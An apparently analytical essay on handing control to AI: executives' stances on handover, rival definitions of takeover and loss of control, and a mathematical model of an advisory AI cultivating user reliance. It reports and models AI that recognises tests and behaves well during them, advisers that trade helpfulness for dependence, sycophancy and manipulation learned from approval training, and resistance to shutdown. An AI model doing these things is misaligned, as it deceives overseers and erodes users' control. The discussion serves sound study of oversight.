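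The plan puts superintelligence, the kind of system to which people might hand control, after roughly a decade of slower, more open development. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, that decade should allow time to solve alignment, spread the benefits of AI and keep unprecedented power out of a few hands. It would also include at least two national elections in most democracies, so voters could reject the plan.

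By 2040, however, when people could be deciding whether to hand over control, they might have lost much of the bargaining power they would need to refuse. In the scenario's economic model, the average person's real wealth grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, partly through a "Citizen's Dividend". Kulveit and colleagues warn that people who live on payments have no labour to withdraw if the payer stops listening to them.

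### Democracy, consent and proof of benevolence

In an essay published in November, the scientist and writer Teslo described what someone who builds AI at a large laboratory had told her. Permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, he said, but he thought nobody could stop superintelligence from arriving, and he saw no other option once it did. He considered AI rule at least better than everyone dying.

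She thinks the promised utopia looks more like a dystopia. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean if people no longer decided the direction of their civilisation, or when most of humanity would consent to such a regime. She also finds hardly any satisfying account of how people would remain useful to one another.

A referendum on handing control to AI would answer only part of the objection about consent. People accept losing an election partly because there will be another one, but a vote for permanent AI rule would bind voters who later changed their minds, as well as everyone born afterwards.

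Teslo also asks how anyone could establish that an AI is benevolent. Suppose developers build 100 candidate systems, ten of which would abuse power. If tests catch nine of those ten and pass all the good ones, 91 systems pass and one of them is dangerous, so the chance of picking a dangerous system at random is about 1 per cent. But if the dangerous systems recognise the tests and behave well during them, all 100 pass and the chance rises to 10 per cent. Alexander's condition is that people determine "to our own satisfaction" that the AI is aligned, but the developers might be equally satisfied in both cases. The only way to test how a system behaves once nobody can overrule it is to put it in that position.

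### Amodei's denial

Mills reported on 25 November, citing people familiar with internal discussions, that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will.

*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei thinks AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and compares handover to autocracy. A central authority might decide more efficiently, but in his view that would not justify giving up self-determination. This directly answers the view of government as a service, because it implies that people would lose something valuable even if every service improved.

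Amodei distinguishes between AI that governs and AI that does tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Amodei calls handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but has a "mixed" view of AI that drives a car, designs a cancer drug or writes software from start to finish. He accepts that some deployments may have to slow down or stop so that people can adapt to job losses.

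The distinction is clear for driving a car and for passing a law, but a lot of government work falls in between. Choosing which families to investigate for benefit fraud, as the Dutch tax authority's model did, is both a task and an exercise of state power over those families. An office could automate one such task after another until its staff decided almost nothing, without ever taking a step that looked like handing over governance. Amodei's rule against deliberately handing over governance may not prevent this.

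His earlier remarks are partly consistent with the denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that in February he said of safety-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Someone can want AI to prevent plane crashes without wanting it to govern. Mills adds that the Anthropic chief has also spoken of many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. His 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" describes one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps on the basis of human values. This is harder to reconcile with the denial, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing.

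Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. According to Parekh, co-founder Tom Brown spoke of a "handoff" in a 2025 interview. Williams also describes handover as mainstream among effective altruists, whose movement has strong influence at Anthropic, and as extremely unpopular with the public. That unpopularity would give Amodei a motive to hide any support for handover, but also to correct a false report that he supports it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds Amodei's denial that he supports handover consistent with his other public statements.

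Nobody has reliable figures on how many people favour handover. Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the AI companies holds some version of the view, and that the share is higher among people in core roles at those companies. The estimate is a newcomer's impression from conversations, and it includes people who are merely resigned to handover. Williams repeats it as the share who support handover, which is a stronger claim.

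### What OpenAI's staff say

Altman has called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea", Castro reports. Altman says that asking people to lose all control over the future in return for a cure for cancer is "a terrible sales pitch". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes Amodei's complaint that rival executives repeat such slogans "without actually doing anything different in their products". The complaint is fair, since OpenAI also sells systems that automate more and more work.

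*The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) is the most detailed case against handover from inside OpenAI, though Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, presents it as his own view. The title refers to a belief he finds throughout the industry, that AI will take increasing control of companies and governments. In a lecture reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people share this belief because they think the outcome is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good. He countered that anyone who held it five or ten years ago would have expected today's AI to cause far more unemployment than it has.

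That is a fair criticism of past forecasts, but replacement may simply take longer than people expected. Ball concedes that he may be wrong. He said many basic tenets of liberalism may have to go if companies run entirely by AI begin to outcompete those run by people.

An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" is less hopeful. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz, roon agrees that it is easy to oppose handing control to AI in principle, but says that organisations of every kind succeed by working with the coming machine world and end up "giving more of oneself to it".

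### Whether anyone has an alternative

Mowshowitz opposes handover but thinks most people who reject it have no workable plan of their own. He considers the alternatives he has seen either worse than handover or too unstable to last. Boaz Barak of OpenAI proposes that people stay in control by monitoring AI closely and keeping aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. Mowshowitz says this would require capping the speed of progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce a cap. In Mowshowitz's view, the industry has no plan.

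Mowshowitz concludes that people should not build superintelligence. He knows of no other plan for avoiding handover that isn't at least as bad. If he is right, an executive who rejects handover but builds superintelligence may cause one without choosing it. Someone might still find such a plan, and *AI 2040* is partly an attempt to gain time to look.

### A choice made by a few people

Chief executives debate this handover in newspapers, so it is hardly unnoticed. Politicians have also joined the debate. Mills quotes Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, as arguing that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

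But people can follow that debate without knowing how much control has already passed to AI. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic disclosed in the filing for its stock-market listing that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to its codebase in September. Amodei says it would not be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models "fully autonomously", but he has not said where the limit should be. A company's managers could knowingly choose to cross such a limit while the public was still debating whether anyone should. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation cited by Mowshowitz, wants governments to require reports on how much of this work companies have automated.

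Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to such small groups deciding for everyone. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026), he attacks Alexander's "plan C", in which the more careful companies build dangerous AI as fast as they can and use their lead to make it safer. Buterin argues that, in practice, this is the same as the plan of people who openly want their own side to dominate. Alexander considers it a fallback, but companies could carry it out without asking anybody else.

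### Whether a choice under pressure is free

Suppose companies A and B each decide whether to keep people in charge of their AI research or hand it over to AI. The invented scores below show how good each outcome is for each company, where 4 is the best.

| | B keeps people in charge | B hands over |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people in charge** | A 3, B 3 | A 1, B 4 |
| **A hands over** | A 4, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

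A scores one point more by handing control to AI, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both companies therefore make a deliberate and informed choice to hand over control and score 2, although they would have preferred the 3 they would each have scored if both had held back. The table does not include the effects on the public.

Pressure alone does not make a choice unfree. A patient with appendicitis may have little alternative to surgery but can still consent to it. Competitive pressure differs from appendicitis, though, because rival companies can agree to wait. One test of a free choice is whether people would still hand over control if their rivals held back. Alexander's argument for a godlike AI passes this test, because he favours it on its merits. Teslo's acquaintance, who would have preferred something else, seems to fail it.

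Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), citing The Information, reports that Sam Altman told OpenAI staff he wanted humans to keep control and favoured an international body like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. But he also told them that OpenAI could not let itself fall behind in the meantime.

The pressure may be weaker than companies suppose. If an unsupervised AI is dangerous even to its owner, being the only company to hand over control might be worth 2 instead of 4. Each company would then do better to hold back as long as it expected the other to do the same, so a credible promise could be enough. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a leading company stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if the others do not follow. Irving also disputes Alexander's view that companies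 would agree to a conditional pause more easily than to an outright one. A conditional promise commits them to act on ambiguous evidence, which companies rarely do. If a company paused and the others followed, it could no longer use its rivals as a reason to resume training.

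## Does a takeover need someone who takes over?

Suppose AI systems overthrow one country's government, while people in a neighboring country vote to let AI govern them. A year later, neither population has any say in how its country is run. Both countries have had a takeover if the word refers to this lack of say, but only the first has if it refers to how the AI gained power.

### Three kinds of loss

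Bales reserves "takeover" for an active seizure, but he also describes three things people could lose without a seizure.

He calls the first *domination*, in which AI systems have illegitimate power over people. Power over someone is roughly the ability to get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't, and it can be harmless. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the players train and who plays where, but does so with their consent and for their benefit. *Incapacitation* is the loss of the means to build a good life, such as food, shelter and friendships. *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the course of civilisation.

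People could suffer one of these losses without the others. Bales imagines AI systems that leave most of the Earth's resources to humans and use the rest of the Milky Way for their own civilisation. People might live well and govern themselves, but they would be disenfranchised because they would have no say in almost everything that happened. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar loss on a smaller scale, which they call relative disempowerment. Their absolute disempowerment is closer to incapacitation.

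AI could also become powerful without people losing anything. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich, and the patients gain too. Bales therefore thinks a further argument is needed to show that powerful AI would leave humans powerless. His own argument is strongest for AI systems whose goals cover long periods and large scales, since these might never have enough resources. The possibility that matters most for a gradual loss of control is that many systems with modest goals might together disenfranchise humanity without any of them aiming to. Bales mentions this in a note but sets it aside.

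### Power that nobody uses

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that power can make people unfree even if nobody ever uses it. *Digital Domination* (2025) illustrates his view with a slave whose kind master never interferes but could do so at any moment. Pettit says one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if the powerful party doesn't have to consider the interests or opinions of those affected.

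Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this definition to a superintelligence that wishes people well. Citizens can be free under a government that has power over them because they can contest its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it. They could do neither with a superintelligence that could defeat any attempt to limit it. It would treat them well only as long as it wanted to, and Sparrow compares them to a kind owner's pets.

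If he is right, people's freedom does not depend on whether the AI seized power or was given it. A population that drifted into dependence would be as unfree as a conquered one if it were equally unable to contest the AI's decisions.

A legal right to overrule the AI might not help much. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) compares the situation to an independent central bank, which is acceptable partly because legislators can change its mandate and occasionally do. Legislators who could not judge the AI's decisions, or run the country without it, would have the right to overrule it but could hardly use that right. The baker is in a better position because overruling the chatbot takes only a few telephone calls. The company that supplies the chatbot may be a greater threat to the baker's freedom than the chatbot itself, because it can change the system without asking.

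According to Charles Sturt University's *Super-AI*, the philosopher Professor Luck argues that if rule by a superintelligence would be bad, lost freedom would not be the reason, as long as the ruler was the right kind of agent. Such an agent would give people as much freedom as possible while keeping the ability to interfere for good reasons. This view is attractive if freedom mainly means having many choices, but Sparrow cares about whether those choices depend on somebody's goodwill. He also considers an AI that could never want to act against people's interests, but he doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence. Even if someone did, the AI's fixed idea of people's interests might come to differ from their own.

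*Power and luck* (2012) discusses a distinction by the political theorist Brian Barry that helps explain why comfort is poor evidence of power. Barry calls the probability of getting what you want without trying "luck", and the amount by which trying raises that probability "decisiveness". Power goes with decisiveness. Suppose the baker wants the shop to sell rye bread. Before the chatbot, the chance was 10 per cent if the baker did nothing and 90 per cent if the baker tried. Now the chatbot usually stocks rye anyway, so the chance is 90 per cent without trying and 95 per cent with it. The baker gets rye bread more often than before, but trying now adds only 5 percentage points to the chance, down from 80.

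### Power over what people want

Pettit's master and slave at least want different things, or could. As Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power* (2013) explains, the sociologist Steven Lukes described a kind of power that removes such disagreement by shaping people's beliefs and desires. He called this "the supreme exercise of power". Earlier theorists had concentrated on behaviour. Robert Dahl looked at who gets their way in an open conflict, and Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz added the power to keep an issue from being raised at all.

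All of these could happen in the bakery. In an open conflict, the baker asks for flour from the old mill and the chatbot orders from the new one anyway. If the chatbot leaves the old mill off every list of suppliers, the question of using it never comes up. Or the baker might read so much about soft white loaves that crusty ones lose their appeal, and then sincerely choose the new mill.

The chatbot is part of the reason the baker no longer wants crusty loaves. The baker could still seem to be in control, because the shop would bake them tomorrow if the baker wanted them.

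This problem is worst for a merged mind. Pettit's definition requires one party that can interfere and another that can object. An implant that took part in someone's reasoning would also influence whether that person had any objection. Conquered people usually know they have lost something and want it back, but a merged person might be satisfied, and neither they nor anyone else could easily tell how much of that satisfaction came from the machine.

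Lukes holds that the powerful can shape other people's wishes without intending to. For example, a feed that learns from clicks might make its users' tastes more predictable even if nobody at the company wanted that. Bales says that AI that influenced civilisation by shaping human preferences would not disenfranchise people in his sense, though he thinks it raises similar issues. Human choices would still determine what happened, but AI would have helped to shape them.

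The difficulty with Lukes's idea is that parents, friends and advertisements shape what everyone wants. We don't usually say that a child who learns to love music has lost power to a piano teacher. To say that a wish isn't really someone's own, we need some idea of what they would have wanted otherwise. The baker could stop using the chatbot for six months and see whether crusty loaves appeal again, but someone who had been merged since childhood would have no earlier tastes to return to.

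People can also seem content when they aren't. The political scientist James Scott, who studied slaves and serfs among others, argued that people who seem to accept their position often express their dissent where their masters can't hear it. A machine that took part in people's thoughts might leave them nowhere to dissent in private.

### One result, four routes

Imagine a country in which AI makes every major decision. It sets the budget, writes the laws and chooses what to build, while people live comfortably. The country could have reached this state in at least four ways:

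- **Coup:** AI systems take control of the army and the government's computers in a week.
- **Drift:** Over forty years, offices and businesses hand their decisions to AI one at a time.
- **Merger:** People, including ministers, buy implants that do more and more of their reasoning, until the machine part settles nearly every question.
- **Informed vote:** After years of honest public debate, 70 per cent of voters choose to let AI govern, as advocates of a handover might hope.

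| | Coup | Drift | Merger | Informed vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Does an agent take power?** | Yes, the AI systems | No | Not unless the machine part seeks it | No, voters give it |
| **Does anyone intend AI to rule?** | The AI systems do | No | Probably not; people want to think better | The majority does |
| **Do people consent?** | No | To the steps, but not to the result | To each upgrade, with wishes that earlier upgrades helped to form | The majority does |
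| **Do people know?** | Yes, at least afterwards | Perhaps not | Perhaps not | Yes |
| **What would reversing it take?** | Defeating the AI | Rebuilding lost skills and institutions | Wanting to reverse it | An AI that accepts a second vote |

Through drift, people can consent to every step without intending the result. The baker agreed to each change but never decided that the chatbot should run the shop. Someone who accepts eight glasses of wine, one at a time, may never have chosen to get drunk. We might still hold the drinker responsible, because most adults know what eight glasses do, but nobody has comparable experience of handing a country's decisions to AI.

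How a change of power happens doesn't determine whether people can reverse it, since a coup could fail after a month and a vote could create a ruler that nobody can ever remove. But it does affect the obstacles they face. After a merger, people might have the skill and the legal right to go back but no longer see any reason to.

Whether each route is a takeover depends on the definition. One definition could borrow Pettit's account of domination and call it a takeover if AI came to dominate people in his sense. Another could be based on consent, which fits the view that a handover people understood and chose would not be a takeover.

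| A takeover happens when... | Coup | Drift | Merger | Informed vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI actively seizes power (Bales)** | Yes | No | Not unless the machine part seeks power | No |
| **AI gains power and humanity loses it** | Yes | Yes | Only if the machine part is not part of humanity | Yes |
| **AI can interfere arbitrarily in people's choices (Pettit's domination)** | Yes | Yes, if people can't contest its decisions | Unclear, because the machine helps to form any objection | Yes, unless voters can take power back |
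| **AI gains power without people's informed consent** | Yes | Yes | Probably | No, at least for the majority |

Under all four definitions, the coup is a takeover, but it's unclear whether the merger is. In the other routes, it's clear which decisions people make and which ones AI makes. In a merger, we first have to decide whether the machine part is part of the person. If it is, as the extended-mind thesis might imply, people still govern the country, though they have changed a great deal. If it isn't, a minister with an implant is much like an official who approves whatever a model recommends.

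### Whether "gradual" names a speed or a mechanism

The phrase "gradual disempowerment" causes similar confusion. In the online post *Consider Tabooing Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt worries that people often use the term for any scenario in which humans lose power slowly. Many readers will think they mean the much more specific theory in the paper by Kulveit and colleagues.

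The two meanings can give opposite answers. Suppose an AI system secretly plots for twenty years, gaining influence over one ministry after another. Humans lose power gradually, but this is not the case the theory describes, because the theory is about a loss that needs no coordinated grab for power. Now suppose AI improves so fast that employers replace nearly all their workers within three years, without any plot. This fits the theory's mechanism, though few people would call the change gradual.

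Published work uses the phrase in both ways. Kulveit and colleagues define their scenario by how it happens, whereas Jedlička applies "gradual disempowerment" to a class of scenarios, including Kasirzadeh's, in which accumulated damage ends in a sudden collapse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as disruptions that build up until a critical event triggers a catastrophe, but its example, in which AI takes people's jobs until they can't afford to live, needs no such event.

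Greenblatt suggests saying "disempowerment which is gradual" for the broad meaning. Someone replied that readers will take "gradual disempowerment" literally whatever its inventors intended, and that writers can clear up misunderstandings as they arise. But these misunderstandings may be hard to spot. Greenblatt mainly worries that people who accept different theories will think they agree, making the idea seem to have wider support than it does.

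The phrase also leaves open how a slow loss of control is related to a seizure. Kulveit and colleagues say little about this in their paper, as one of them acknowledged in an online reply. That author is interested in gradual disempowerment partly because they think it makes a takeover more likely. If so, the slow loss of control and the seizure could be two stages of one process.

### How official reports define loss of control

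Official documents mostly use the term "loss of control" rather than "takeover", but their definitions differ. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines it as a scenario in which one or more AI systems are no longer under anyone's control and there is "no clear path to regaining control". In the *active* kind, AI systems undermine human control, for example by hiding what they are doing or resisting shutdown. In the *passive* kind, people delegate important decisions to AI systems and stop overseeing them, because the decisions are too fast or complex to check or because people trust the systems. The report concentrates on the active kind because most researchers do, and notes that the passive kind has received particularly little study.

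The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) keeps nearly the same definition, but requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. Drift could easily meet this condition. But a footnote limits the discussion to active loss of control, and the report covers some effects of over-reliance in a separate section on human autonomy. By contrast, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) explicitly includes scenarios in which people passively cede control. It adds that people could deliberately cause a loss of control by releasing highly autonomous systems.

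The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is narrower. As quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), it concerns people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A tax office might be able to switch off its model at any time but have nobody left who could do the work. It wouldn't have lost control of the model in this sense, though it may have lost control of tax policy. California's Senate Bill 53 also includes loss of control among the incidents that AI developers must report. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common definition clear enough to act on, in writing about AI or in other safety-critical industries.

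A narrow definition also limits what the evidence can show. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation in systems available up to mid-2025. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence, not a probability. They left out passive loss of control, so their rating is not evidence for or against drift.

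They also describe four kinds of control, taken from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, that fit the baker's history rather well. Under *explicit* control, the chatbot orders exactly the ten sacks that the baker asked for. Under *implicit* control, it also avoids having them delivered on a day when the shop is closed. Under *intention-based* control, it works out that the baker wants good, cheap flour and finds some. Under *delegated* control, it orders whatever it expects the baker to approve of, without waiting for a request. Uuk and colleagues report that Yampolskiy thinks full delegation amounts to losing control. The baker could reach full delegation without the chatbot ever disobeying.

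In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object that most definitions of loss of control are about controlling AI, whereas people care about controlling their own lives. They define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. A goal that would come about anyway doesn't count, so nobody controls the sunrise. On this definition, people can lose control without AI gaining any. For example, fake AI-written submissions can swamp a research journal until its editors can no longer do their job, even though no machine runs the journal.

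The same could be true of a whole country after drift. Thousands of separate systems might each make a small part of every decision, with none able to set a goal for the country and achieve it. People would have lost control without anyone or anything gaining it. "Takeover" would be a poor name for this even on the broad definition, which requires AI to gain power as well as humanity to lose it.

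### Which part of the disagreement is verbal

We can test whether this disagreement is about language by dropping the word "takeover" and seeing what people still disagree about. Bales could agree with Kulveit and colleagues that a coup involves a seizure, that drift doesn't, and that both could leave humanity with almost no influence. Whether to call drift a takeover would then be a question about language, as would much of the dispute over "gradual disempowerment".

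People also disagree partly because they use the word "control" in different senses. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy argues that if a friendly superintelligence knows better than people and decides what will keep them happy and safe, the AI is in control. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could "increase our effective control of the situation". These claims are compatible if the first is about control over the AI and the second is about our ability to get what we want. Under Barry's distinction between luck and power, though, people might get more of what they want through luck while having less power.

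Definitions can still have practical effects. Bales finds it hard to separate what counts as disempowerment from how bad it is, and the word "takeover" makes people want to resist. A regulator that adopted the European wording would also have no obvious reason to investigate the tax office, since the office's staff can still switch off the model.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same words. Sparrow and Luck disagree about whether people should mind living under a kind ruler they can't remove, which is a question about values. Whether drift could become complete, and whether people could then reverse it, are questions of fact. The merger is also more than a question of wording, because someone deciding whether to accept an implant needs to know whether the wishes they have afterwards will still be their own.

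## How advice alone can shift control: a mathematical model

At first the baker's chatbot could only give advice. Some AI safety researchers have proposed permanently limiting powerful AI to that role. Such a system, often called an *oracle*, would only answer questions, and people would be free to ignore its answers.

In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, published in August 2026, Adam Oberman argues that this freedom protects people in a single exchange but not necessarily over a long relationship. He gives the example of someone who asks an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them. A year later, the driver follows each route turn by turn and could not work it out alone. The driver still wants to reach the same places but has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

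### How reliance grows

Oberman's model divides the relationship into rounds, with one message from the adviser in each. Reliance in round *t* is a number e(t) between 0 and 1. If e(t) is 0.3, the person does what the adviser recommends 30 per cent of the time and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance changes according to this rule:

e(t+1) = (1 − d) e(t) + n (1 − e(t))

The first term is the reliance left from the previous round, where *d* is the fraction that fades each round. The second term is new reliance, where *n* is how strongly the adviser's messages build reliance and 1 − e(t) is the share of behaviour that doesn't yet follow the advice. Growth slows as that share shrinks. The value of *n* might be high for a flattering message and is zero for a plain answer.

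The numbers in this example are invented and are not Oberman's. Suppose the baker starts with a reliance of 0.05, every message has an *n* of 0.01, and *d* is 0.002. After one round, reliance is 0.998 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0594, an increase of less than one percentage point. No later round raises it by more.

| Rounds | Reliance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 5.9% |
| 71 | 50% |
| 200 | 76% |
| Long run | 83% |

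If the baker consults the chatbot once a day, reliance passes 50 per cent in about ten weeks. It levels off at n / (n + d), where each round's gain equals the amount that fades. Here that is 0.01 / 0.012, or about 83 per cent. If reliance faded ten times as fast, it would level off at 33 per cent. Small steps therefore add up to most of a person's behaviour only if the habit fades more slowly than the messages build it.

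### What a person can still guarantee

Oberman measures a person's power by what they can secure no matter what the adviser says. The person's *guaranteed value* is how well things would go, by their own standards, if they picked the best plan available and the adviser then sent the most harmful messages it could.

In his simplest example, someone chooses in each round between a hard task they value, worth 1, and an easy one worth 0. Without advice, they always do the hard task. A hostile adviser always recommends the easy one, so the person does the hard task only when they ignore the advice. Their guaranteed value per round is therefore 1 − e(t). In the illustration above, this value would fall from 0.95 at the start to 0.5 after 71 rounds and towards 0.17 in the long run.

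The guarantee can't rise as reliance grows, because an adviser with more influence can imitate one with less. Suppose reliance rises from 30 to 50 per cent, so the person now follows half of all messages. A hostile adviser could send its old harmful messages six times in ten and otherwise tell the person to do what they already intended. The person would then follow a harmful message 30 per cent of the time, as before, so the adviser can do at least as much damage as it used to. This proof assumes that the adviser can recommend anything the person might do, which is realistic for a chatbot.

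A kind adviser lowers the guarantee too. If it always recommends the hard task, the person does that task every round and loses nothing, but at a reliance of 0.5 they could secure only half of it if the adviser changed. Oberman intends this as a mathematical version of Pettit's idea of domination. He also defines an overall measure of loss that credits the adviser for actual help, and on that measure the kind adviser does no harm. Sparrow would presumably care about the guarantee, and Luck about the overall loss.

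### When building reliance pays

Oberman then asks whether an adviser would have any reason to build reliance. He assumes that its reward in each round equals the user's approval, and that users approve more of an adviser they already rely on because they second-guess it less. The adviser can either give the most helpful answer or *cultivate*, which means sending a slightly less useful message that builds reliance. Cultivating loses some approval now and gains a little in every later round.

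Whether this is worthwhile depends on the adviser's patience, or how much later rounds count. In Oberman's main example, cultivating costs 0.1 units of approval. With a new user, it raises reliance by 0.01, which adds 0.01 units of approval in every later round. If each round counts 90 per cent as much as the one before, all the later rounds together are worth nine immediate ones. The gain is then 0.09, less than the cost. At 95 per cent, the later rounds are worth 19 immediate ones, and the gain is 0.19. The general threshold is

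patience threshold = c / (a n + c (1 − d))

where *c* is the approval lost by cultivating and *a* is how much approval rises with reliance. In the example *a* is 1 and reliance never fades, so the threshold is about 0.91. If reliance faded by 5 per cent a round, the threshold would be just above 0.95, and an adviser with a patience of 0.95 would simply answer.

Without fading, that adviser does best by cultivating reliance for the first 64 rounds and then giving plain answers. By then reliance is about 47 per cent, and the adviser stops because too little of the user's behaviour is left to gain influence over. With a patience of 0.99, it would continue until reliance reached about 90 per cent.

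The adviser in this model seeks influence as a means of getting approval, and need not value control for its own sake. The model falls somewhere between drift and a seizure of power. The adviser increases its influence on purpose, but each message looks harmless and the user is free to refuse every one.

### Fifteen rounds or sixteen

Suppose the user's reliance resets to zero at the end of each session. A message that builds reliance can then increase later approval only until the session ends. With a patience of 0.95, cultivating reliance in the first round of a fifteen-round session gains about 0.097 units of approval, slightly less than the 0.1 it loses. In a sixteen-round session, it gains about 0.102. The best strategy therefore includes cultivating reliance in sixteen-round sessions but never in fifteen-round ones, even though the system and its reward are the same.

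This switch is less dramatic than it sounds. In the sixteen-round session only the first message cultivates, and reliance reaches just 1 per cent. Applying Oberman's formulas to longer sessions gives a more gradual picture:

| Rounds before a reset | Messages that cultivate | Reliance reached |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0% |
| 16 | 1 | 1% |
| 30 | 12 | 11% |
| 60 | 34 | 29% |
| No reset | 64 | 47% |

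Oberman concludes that "the dangerous capability is not intelligence; it is persistence." This conclusion depends on cultivation requiring a short-term sacrifice from the adviser. If flattery pleases users immediately and also builds their reliance, the adviser sacrifices nothing, the threshold falls to zero, and even an impatient adviser in a short session has a reason to flatter.

There is some evidence that this happens. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to a model update, and later said this may have helped make the model sycophantic, or too agreeable. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that people trusted a sycophantic model more. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024), models trained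 on approval from simulated users learned to manipulate those who were vulnerable to it.

Longer-term training could help or make matters worse. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) object that developers now rely heavily on users' immediate preferences. They want training to account for people's well-being over months and years, but they warn against measuring this by retention or continued engagement. Oberman's threshold supports that warning, because an adviser trained to win approval over a year has more reason to cultivate reliance than one trained to win approval for a single reply.

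### What caps and resets can do

A regulator might test an adviser before release and find that people ignore it almost completely. The regulator could infer little from this about the following year, because the adviser's messages can increase people's reliance on it after the test. Checking messages one at a time doesn't solve the problem either. A message can build reliance while recommending what the person was going to do anyway, so an inspector who looked only at the recommendations would find nothing wrong. Oberman proves that the level of influence at launch does not by itself guarantee any limit on the eventual loss short of losing everything.

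A cap imposed from outside works better. If it kept reliance permanently below 20 per cent, the person choosing between the hard and easy tasks could always secure at least 80 per cent of the value. The adviser might still have a reason to cultivate reliance up to the cap.

A cap also doesn't undo harm that has already happened. Suppose the chatbot advises the baker every week to sell the shop, and a cap holds reliance at 5 per cent. In the model, the chance that the baker still owns the shop is 95 per cent after one week, 49 per cent after 14 weeks and about 1 per cent after 90. A real baker who had refused thirteen times would probably be less likely to give in than at first, so the model exaggerates this danger. But if a decision can't be reversed, even a small influence may eventually be enough to bring it about.

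Frequent resets can remove an adviser's reason to cultivate the person it advises, as in the fifteen-round sessions. They don't limit its influence over someone who already trusts it at the start, and they don't reverse a sale.

It is also unclear how anyone would carry out such a reset. In the model, a reset restores the person's independence, but a company can erase only the chatbot's memory. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought advice from chatbots for five days. Willingness to follow the advice rose slightly even among those whose chatbot remembered nothing from earlier sessions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can also all carry memories from one conversation to the next (*PersistBench*, 2026).

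Both safeguards have drawbacks. A cap restricts good advice as well as bad, and resets remove the continuity that makes an adviser useful. Someone also has to enforce the cap, and Oberman points out that the people who do this in an institution would be AI users themselves. His guarantee therefore covers one relationship and not a whole society.

### What the model leaves out

Oberman assumes that people's wishes stay the same, and leaves changing wishes for future work. The model therefore can't describe a baker who comes to prefer soft white loaves because of the chatbot, or a merged mind whose machine part helps to form its wishes. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, partly avoid this difficulty by measuring power as the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals, whichever ones a person has. But a person could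 keep that ability and still use it for goals an adviser had suggested.

The model also leaves out one of the best uses of advice, which is to help people form their own plans. In the model, people either comply or do what they would have done without the advice. But a driver told to turn left might infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Someone who thinks about the advice can guarantee at least as much as the model predicts, and possibly more, so Oberman's figures may overstate the loss for careful users.

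The model uses a single number for a person's reliance on the adviser across every subject, and that number doesn't depend on whether the advice is good. But the baker may trust the chatbot completely about flour and hardly at all about the lease. The baker also stopped calling the mills because the advice mostly turned out well, whereas Oberman's adviser gains influence through messages designed to build dependence. That assumption suits a worst-case guarantee better than a prediction of how most people will behave.

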